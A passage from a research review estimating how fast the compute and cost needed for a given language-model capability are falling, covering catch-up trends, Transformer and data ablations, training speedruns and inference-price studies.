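A smaller k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute adds less capability, better methods must account for more of the progress, so b rises faster. The formula then divides this larger rise by the smaller k, and the exponential magnifies the result. The range of 1-fold to 50-fold runs from the bottom of the Llama 2 interval to the top of the Llama 3.1 interval. The researchers are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

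Using all the models avoids relying on three families but brings back the older problem that newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. As a result, k includes part of the benefit of better methods, and the 2.7-fold estimate is probably too low. Fitting compute and release date together instead gave an estimate of 20-fold (7 to 40). Two reasonable ways of analysing similar data give answers that differ by a factor of seven.

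### Following the cheapest model at each level

Much higher estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Scher measures only catch-up progress and includes savings from distillation, which the main Rosetta Stone estimate tries to exclude.

Scher combines capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, with Epoch's estimates of training compute. For each score threshold, such as 20 points, he selects the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a best-fit line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute.

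| Score threshold | Record holders | Period covered | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median across the thresholds is 16-fold a year. The other headline figure, about 60-fold, is an average of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, with weights Scher chose by judgement. It depends heavily on the 45-point threshold, where the slope is 30,000-fold a year, based on six models spanning less than seven months. Without that threshold, the same weights give about 25-fold.

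Errors in the compute estimates also matter more here than in the other methods. A model becomes a record holder by having unusually low compute, so the method tends to select models with underestimated compute. Early versions of the analysis gave a decline of about 200-fold a year because Epoch's database had the wrong compute for two models.

One critic attributed the high result to two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The critic argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a great improvement. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less estimated compute. A week of progress in training methods could not explain a difference that large.

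Scher repeated the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16-fold, and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic accepted that the two models didn't drive the overall result, but still thought a method with such widely scattered slopes was unreliable. Both agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

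The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on the index's tests, although it took about 11 times less compute to train. At that pace, the compute needed to train a given capability would fall about 46-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the tests, so some of the saving in training came from using more compute at inference.

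After considering other evidence, Scher forecasts a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The median seems a better guide to catch-up than the 60-fold figure in the title, because a single erratic threshold can't move it much.

### GPT-3, gpt-oss-20b and Ho's estimate

A simpler check is to compare two models trained with about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does substantially better on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. Anson Ho of Epoch AI uses the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to do as well. The estimate implies that training efficiency improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years.

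This comparison covers a longer period than Scher's data and doesn't depend on a trend line fitted to a few record-setting models. But it uses only one pair of models and one test, and gpt-oss-20b can reason before it answers, which GPT-3 wasn't trained to do.

Ho's best guess in 2026, based on all this evidence, is that the compute needed falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this is meant to cover all training, including post-training. It is a personal judgement that Ho says could easily change. He believes the rate is at least several-fold a year mainly because quite different methods all give a rate that high. That is reasonable, but the methods share much of their data and some weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear.

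*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to favour the lower part of Ho's range. It used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, and the limit kept rising only in mathematics. If methods had improved 10-fold a year for every skill, we would expect later models to exceed more of these limits. However, some gains may not show in the results, because scores can barely rise once they are near a test's maximum.

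Several other publications from 2026 use the older estimates. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold and cites Ho and Scher. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still listed halving times of 8.4 months for language and 9 months for images, which are based on models from 2023 and earlier.

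### Missing compute and post-training

Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement in capability that growth in training compute doesn't account for, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. Any compute missing from the data therefore looks like better methods. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model but outsiders count only 5 × 10^24, the model will seem twice as efficient as it is.

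Outsiders have to estimate compute for many of the most important models. Mertens and colleagues, for example, found figures for the large proprietary models only on a website that publishes its own estimates, though their broad conclusions held when they left those models out. A model's compute figure also usually excludes the compute that went into any larger model whose outputs helped train it, which makes distilled models look especially efficient.

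Post-training can bias the estimates in either direction. The 2024 study measures how well models predict ordinary text, so it misses most of the value of teaching them to follow instructions or solve problems, and its estimate of overall progress is too low. Scher's test scores reflect post-training, but his compute figures generally leave it out, so newer models can look more efficient than they are. He thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of models in his data, but notes that some, such as Grok 4, used a lot.

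Developers may also prepare their models for popular tests, which would raise scores more than real ability. The Rosetta Stone paper checked for this by comparing tests that leading developers report with tests that they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported tests, a difference that could be due to chance and is small next to normal progress of 0.55 units a year. This suggests that test preparation isn't the main source of the measured gains, at least up to 2025.

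There is very little evidence on how quickly post-training is improving. Ho's list for Epoch AI includes an informal figure of 3-fold a year from Anthropic, which the company did not explain. It also includes an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics tests. That gain came from one new technique, and we can't infer from it how often developers will find another. To work out a yearly rate, researchers would need to know how much compute developers use for post-training, which few developers publish.

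## Do the training gains come from new algorithms, better data or larger scale?

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. Anson Ho of Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2. Ho finds this suspicious because the two models are built in much the same way. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, and another large part from a few inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow.

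### Testing one improvement at a time

Before 2017, language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size set of numbers as its memory. By the thousandth token, everything useful about the previous 999 has to fit into those numbers. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a separate record of each earlier token. A calculation called attention combines these records, weighted by their relevance to the current token. During training, a Transformer can also process all the tokens of a text at once, which keeps chips busier, but FLOP counts don't show this advantage.

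In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute the Transformer and several later improvements save. Their basic method is ablation, which means replacing one component of a model with an older version, retraining the model and measuring how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about one 20,000th as many as Chinchilla, and a target loss of 5.3.

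| Newer component | Older component | Purpose | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW | SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters at each training step | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Lets the network learn more than simple weighted sums | 1.17 |
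| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | Simplifies the normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | Earlier schedules | Changes the size of the training steps over time | Under 1.05 |

Each of these improvements yields less than a twofold gain. Papers that introduced such improvements generally reported much larger gains than later comparisons found.

The gains also don't multiply as researchers usually assume. When the team replaced four components of its modern Transformer with older ones, multiplying the individual losses predicted a 3.55-fold drop in efficiency, but the measured drop was only 1.33-fold. For the full change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, and the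 test would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

### Two gains that grow with compute

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was not a constant 7.9. It rose to 29 when the researchers set a stricter loss target, which both models needed more compute to reach. To see how the gap changes, they trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, and fitted a scaling law to each:

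loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The measured α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The Transformers' loss therefore falls faster as compute grows, which widens their lead over the LSTM. The improvements made after 2017 hardly changed α, so their benefit is about the same at every scale tested.

The switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling also matters more in larger training runs. Kaplan and colleagues' fits imply that parameters should grow with training compute C as C^0.73 and tokens as only C^0.27, while under the Chinchilla rule both grow as roughly C^0.5. With 10^23 FLOP, the Kaplan formula gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens.

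Gundlach and colleagues work out the cost of the mistake by putting the Kaplan recommendation into the loss formula from the Chinchilla study. Their equation gives the following savings from switching rules:

| Training compute | Saving |
|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2-fold |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4-fold |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7-fold |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18-fold |

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake cost little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

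Combining these two changes with the smaller ones, the current version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switches to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1,300. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. The paper set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions could all contribute to it.

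The first version of the paper gave larger figures, which some commentary still quotes. It put the gain at 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023 and 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025, with 91% from the two scale-dependent changes. The proportions barely changed between versions, but the total for 2012 to 2023 halved, so it is best to treat that total as rough.

### Measured progress without a new method

Scale-dependent gains can make efficiency appear to rise even when methods don't change. Suppose nobody invents a new method after 2018, and developers keep training the same 2017-style Transformer but increase the compute 4.2-fold each year, which is about the historical rate. The table shows how much more compute an LSTM would need to match each year's model, calculated from the paper's fitted curves.

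| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the 2018 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 × 10^19 FLOP | 130-fold | None |
| 2020 | 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 340-fold | None |
| 2022 | 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 880-fold | None |
| 2024 | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 2,200-fold | None |

Algorithmic efficiency grows 60% a year when measured against the LSTM but not at all when measured against the 2018 Transformer, and both calculations are correct. A developer who stays at 10^19 FLOP keeps the same 130-fold advantage every year, so only developers who can afford larger runs benefit from the growth.

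The paper makes a similar comparison for modern mixture-of-experts models and finds growth of about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It finds no growth relative to ordinary Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient. This assumption may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay, cites one study that estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold advantage at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the advantage grows with compute.

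Byrnes concludes that the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated is mostly an artefact of their method. One commenter on his essay doubted this, because the data Ho and colleagues used include many Transformers from different years, trained with different amounts of compute. The commenter argued that if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistical fit should have shown no progress after 2018. That seems right in principle, though the close link between compute and release date makes the results very noisy.

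Scale-dependence also can't explain every estimate of fast progress. In the imaginary world above, the compute needed to match a capability that some Transformer already had would never fall. But by Scher's catch-up estimates, it falls about 16-fold a year. Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b also shows a large gain, even though the two models used about the same compute, so something other than scale must have improved.

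### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of this improvement comes from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite a practically identical architecture and training setup. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger dataset with a great deal of mathematics, code and question-answering material, much of it written by other models.

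Developers improve their data in several ways:

- They filter it. GPT-2's developers used web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. Newer datasets start from crawls of the whole web, and their creators train a separate program to pick out the pages that are most useful for training.
- They pay experts. Doctors, scientists and others write questions and worked answers for AI companies. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.
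- They build practice environments, such as copies of popular websites, in which models learn to carry out tasks.
- They use models to write new training text, called synthetic data, or distil a stronger model into a smaller one.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

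Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence and relies on his experience in the field. Counting better data as efficiency is also a problem, because the data is usually better for particular purposes. He expects that Llama 2 would answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3. That difference matters little to users, but it means that the size of the gain depends on which abilities the tests cover.

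Ho and colleagues based the 22,000-fold figure on how well models predict standard collections of text. Byrnes points out that better training data helps only slightly with that. A model trained on textbooks may be much better at answering science questions but no better at predicting the next word of a random web page. Better data is therefore a good explanation for fast progress on tests such as those Scher used, but a weak one for the 22,000-fold figure. Scale-dependence probably explains more of that figure.

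### Old and new data with old and new models

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. Because loss isn't comparable across models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

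At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51-fold a year, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year. Changing both together gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. As in the ablations, combining separately measured improvements exaggerates the total.

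This is the best evidence so far that data has contributed more than model design, but it may not hold for large models. A small model can't store much, so it benefits from carefully chosen training text. A large model has room for mediocre text as well, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train it without many repetitions. Patel and Han say such repetition gives worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, the gain from better data shrinks with scale, while the gain from switching to Transformers grows.

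The experiment could also underestimate the gains from better data. Most of the datasets are different selections from the same web crawl, so the result leaves out expert-written and synthetic text. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests are mainly in ordinary English and cover little of what The Pile adds.

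Patel and Han also warn against judging model research by compute savings alone. Much of it has made large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such an improvement may be useless in a small test but essential in a run that costs $100 million.

### How much is left for algorithms?

Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He excludes the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allows a factor of about 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, at most 1.5 for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for inventions they didn't cover.

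He puts everything else in separate categories. Some inventions let models handle much longer texts, and he doesn't know how to quantify their value. Others adapt software to particular chips. He thinks these can save a lot at first but soon reach a ceiling, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. Better data is another category. The last covers changes such as reasoning and image handling, which add capabilities and don't fit easily into a measure of efficiency.

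The ceiling on chip use is relevant to Amodei's guess, in a January 2025 essay, that algorithms were improving perhaps 4-fold a year. Over seven years, that would be a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds incredible. However, Amodei was describing the current rate and may believe that progress used to be slower. Byrnes also suspects that some gains are counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips. Communication between chips becomes harder, and the share falls to 40%. If engineers bring it back to 60%, they may call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but the company is only getting the full benefit of chips already counted in the compute figures. A commenter's list of large training runs supports this view. The runs achieved 30% of peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and between 38% and 55% in 2024, with no sign of a lasting exponential rise.

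As a check on his account, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took a week on 32 of Google's chips and cost about $43,000. Karpathy can now match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with three hours on eight H100s, for $73. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost might divide as follows:

| Source | Factor |
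|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software adapted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Byrnes chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600. He based the hardware figure on a published trend of 30% a year and guessed the others to show that his account could be true. Without the hardware gain, a 100-fold gain remains over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. That total is more certain than its division among the factors, though it applies to a model that is tiny by today's standards.

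### Evidence from training speedruns

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides more detailed evidence. Since 2024, participants have competed to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The model can use at most about 124 million parameters per token, and the training data stay the same, so faster times can't come from better chips or better data. Every record comes with its code and training log.

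In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) finds a total gain of roughly 30-fold. The contest is only about two years old, but it started from a model much like GPT-2, so he treats the gain as progress since 2019, which works out to about 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer calculations, with changes to the architecture contributing the most. Faster software accounted for only about 1.1-fold, perhaps because the starting program was already highly optimised.

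The speedrun's 1.6-fold rate is close to what the first version of *On the Origin* implies for models trained with 10^18 FLOP, but this is partly a coincidence. The paper's rate covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the gain from switching to Transformers, while the speedrun's rate does not include that gain. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the paper's experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, but the speedrun's rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach thinks his team probably missed some inventions from that period.

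A 30-fold gain is also well above Byrnes's limit of 10. Part of the difference may be because people who compete on one model size and one loss target will find tricks that work only there. The contest's founder has said that some of the record-breaking changes aren't likely to work in larger models, and the gains are slightly smaller in the contest's 350-million-parameter version. Even so, the contest is good evidence that many small improvements can add up to more than the ablations suggest.

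Gundlach also uses Karpathy's earlier reproductions of GPT-2 to estimate the effect of data. The largest GPT-2 probably processed about 100 billion tokens, and Karpathy matched it on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. The smallest GPT-2 needed perhaps ten times as many tokens as its reproduction. Combining a tenfold data gain with the speedrun results gives a total gain of 300-fold since 2019, or about 2.2-fold a year.

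But part of this comes from having more text, rather than better text. OpenAI had a small dataset and went through it about ten times, while Karpathy had enough text to use each page once. OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more cheaply by collecting more pages of the same quality. Gundlach thinks quality alone gave a 2-fold to 4-fold gain, well below the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured. Their 2019 dataset had only about 9 billion tokens, but that was probably enough for their small training runs, so the difference more likely comes from the choice of tests and datasets.

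### Extrapolation and post-training

The case for scale-dependence rests on very small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than about 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated the curves to about 10^23 FLOP. Ho objects that the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude, and that the way gains depend on scale might change over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's α by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain each time.

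The comparison also needs a well-tuned LSTM, and few people have looked for the best way to train LSTMs on large amounts of web text. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching off dropout, a standard technique for preventing LSTMs from memorising their data, lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Tuning other settings could further narrow the gap with Transformers. However, a separate study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do.

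A larger omission from all these experiments is post-training. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Forethought thinks this technique probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can strengthen anything, and small models seem to stop improving much sooner. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the Transformer's gain changes with compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning.

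Scale-dependence also fits recent history poorly. Ho noted in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If progress came mainly from scaling up the Transformer, it should have slowed. He thinks better data explains this period more easily, though the two explanations can overlap, because better data may change how quickly performance improves with compute.

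## How fast is the cost of running a given capability falling?

A company trains a model once but pays for computing every time someone uses it. Studies that count all the tokens a model uses find that the lowest cost of reaching a given test score has fallen roughly 5- to 13-fold each year. Some widely quoted estimates run up to 900-fold a year, while an index covering the whole market fell by only about 40% a year.

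### What the customer pays for

Providers usually charge per million tokens, so the price of a task depends on how many tokens it takes as well as on the price of each one. In simplified form:

price per task = tokens used × (chip cost per hour ÷ tokens per hour) ÷ (1 − margin)

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and the provider achieves 30% of its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the chip can process about 7.7 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.39 per million. A seller with a 60% margin would charge $0.97 per million, and a task that uses 10,000 tokens would cost the buyer about one cent.

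Model size affects the cost of running a model most, according to *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, a 2025 analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech. The more active parameters a model has (those it uses for each token), the more arithmetic the chip must do and the more data it must read from memory.

Real price lists charge different rates for new input, cached input and output. Output costs more than input because a model can read many input tokens at once but has to write its output one token at a time. Providers discount cached input, which is text the model has already processed and stored. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol as $2.00 per million new input tokens, $0.20 for cached input and $10.00 for output.

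These differences matter a lot for agents, which work in many steps and reread their earlier work at each one. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds that in coding tasks with the Chinese model Kimi K3 at the lowest reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost. Output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

### How providers make tokens cheaper

Developers and providers have several ways to produce a token with less computing or to keep their chips busier:

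- Smaller models: a developer can train a small model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, or distil a larger model into it.
- Mixture-of-experts: Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It therefore needs about 24 times less arithmetic per token than the older Qwen2.5-72B. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the tests that Scher used, so the saving per test was only about threefold.
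- Quantization: the provider stores the parameters in fewer bits, so the chip has less data to read, though the answers may get worse.
- Batching: the chip serves many users at once. If it takes 10 milliseconds to read a 70 GB model, it can write 100 tokens per second for one user, or 10,000 per second in total for 100 users. The gain stops when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. On a chip that performs a full 2 × 10^15 operations per second, twice the peak speed in the pricing example above, this happens at about 140 users, ignoring the time needed to read each user's stored text.
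- Speculative decoding: a small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then adds one of its own. If it accepts three drafted tokens, it has produced four tokens while reading its parameters only once.

These savings overlap. For example, speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it helps less when batching has already filled that capacity.

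### The cost of reaching the same score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much all this has saved. It takes token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, using each model's cheapest provider, and multiplies them by the number of tokens the model used when Epoch AI tested it. The result is the cost of running the whole test, so a model with a low price per token doesn't look inexpensive if it uses many tokens.

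For each test, they fitted this formula:

log(cost of running the test) = a + b × performance + c × time

Here c is the rate at which cost changes among models with the same performance. If c is −1.67 a year, for example, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main results include a model only if no earlier model was both better and cheaper. The table shows the yearly fall in cost, with 90% confidence intervals.

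| Test | All models | Open models | Open models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | Too little data | Too little data |

The open models are useful because anyone can host them. Competition between hosts should keep prices close to the cost of running the models, so a fall in price probably reflects a real gain in efficiency. The researchers assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year. Dividing that out leaves a gain of about 3-fold a year from algorithms, which here includes better data and distillation. Using Epoch's newer estimate that performance per dollar grows 49% a year would give almost the same result, about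 3.1-fold.

The 3-fold figure depends more on the decision to include only good-value models. Among all open models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the hardware gain alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed or skills that the test doesn't measure. A customer who always chooses the best-value model for this job therefore gets the faster rate. For programming, the interval is so wide that the data are consistent with no progress.

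### Why Epoch's earlier figures are so much higher

Epoch AI found a much faster decline when it looked at the price per token of reaching a given level of performance on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year, and the rates for other benchmarks and performance levels ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

The GPT-4 example starts with GPT-4, at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and ends with Microsoft's Phi 4, at $0.12 in December 2024. Between those two points, the price fell about 27-fold a year. Epoch's figure of 40-fold is higher because it is the slope of a line fitted to all six record-low prices, and that line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

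The highest rates of decline come from very short periods. Epoch's price trend for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond is based on four models released over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12. The fitted line implies a fall of nearly 900-fold a year, but nobody has observed a 900-fold fall at that level of performance. Epoch warns that the fastest trends are recent and may not last.

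Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimates. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they leave out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. In both studies, the rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

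### Why bills can rise while prices fall

The best models use far more computing per task than their predecessors. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-holding model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if the price of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the cost of the best result rises 10-fold. The trend rests on only five to seven record holders per test, but its direction is plausible. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

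Some of the progress in test scores comes from spending more. Among good-value models, performance on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test fixed. The effect was smaller in mathematics and programming, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

Newer models can do the same work with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes a comparison by Epoch in which OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of a set of mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million tokens at its low-effort setting. Token use is falling for old capabilities, but it is rising at the frontier because customers and developers use the savings to attempt harder problems.

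Agents raise the cost of using a model because each step sends much of the same text through it again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that this makes agentic coding much more expensive than chat, even with discounts for cached text. The cost is also hard to predict, since the most expensive run on a given problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

### Has the price of a completed task fallen?

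*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure how fast prices are falling across the whole market. Zhu collected about 21,000 list prices and estimated each model's capability from its scores on 64 benchmarks. A regression then separates the effect of capability on price from the effect of the month, so the monthly effects show how the price of a given capability changes over time.

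In the first version of the paper, Zhu reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling and may have risen, even though the price per token was dropping. This would mean reasoning models used enough extra tokens per task to offset the whole saving. Zhu has since withdrawn the result because it depends on the method and the period studied. The table converts the revised estimates from logarithms to percentages.

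| Method | Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months in one regression | April 2025 – July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Rolling 7-month windows | September 2025 – July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Rolling 13-month windows | March – July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months, so the data can't show whether a model's token use changed. To settle the question, someone would have to measure token use every month.

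Zhu's result for the price per token is more solid. The price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Following the prices of individual models, as statistical agencies do for software, gives only about 7%. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, and most of the savings come from new models that perform better at a similar price. Half of the total fall came in two of the 18 months, and Zhu's price index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

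A 40% fall means the same money buys only 1.7 times as much, far below the other estimates. The index gives every listed price equal weight, including prices that few customers pay, while the faster estimates follow the best-value models. In a check on 56 models in 2025, weighting prices by usage raised the estimated yearly fall from about 7-fold to 21-fold. Those models were unusual, since even their unweighted prices fell much faster than the index, but the check suggests that equal weighting understates how much active buyers save.

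### Prices in 2026

Epoch's September 2026 report *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, or 47% a quarter. It tracks the cheapest model that can reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Unlike Epoch's earlier study, it counts the tokens used, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article.

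In the report's most striking example, o3 scored 81% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold a year, which is unusually fast even among Epoch's own results. Costs fell 39% to 43% a quarter in games, or about 7-fold to 9-fold a year, and 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics, or about 16-fold to 19-fold a year.

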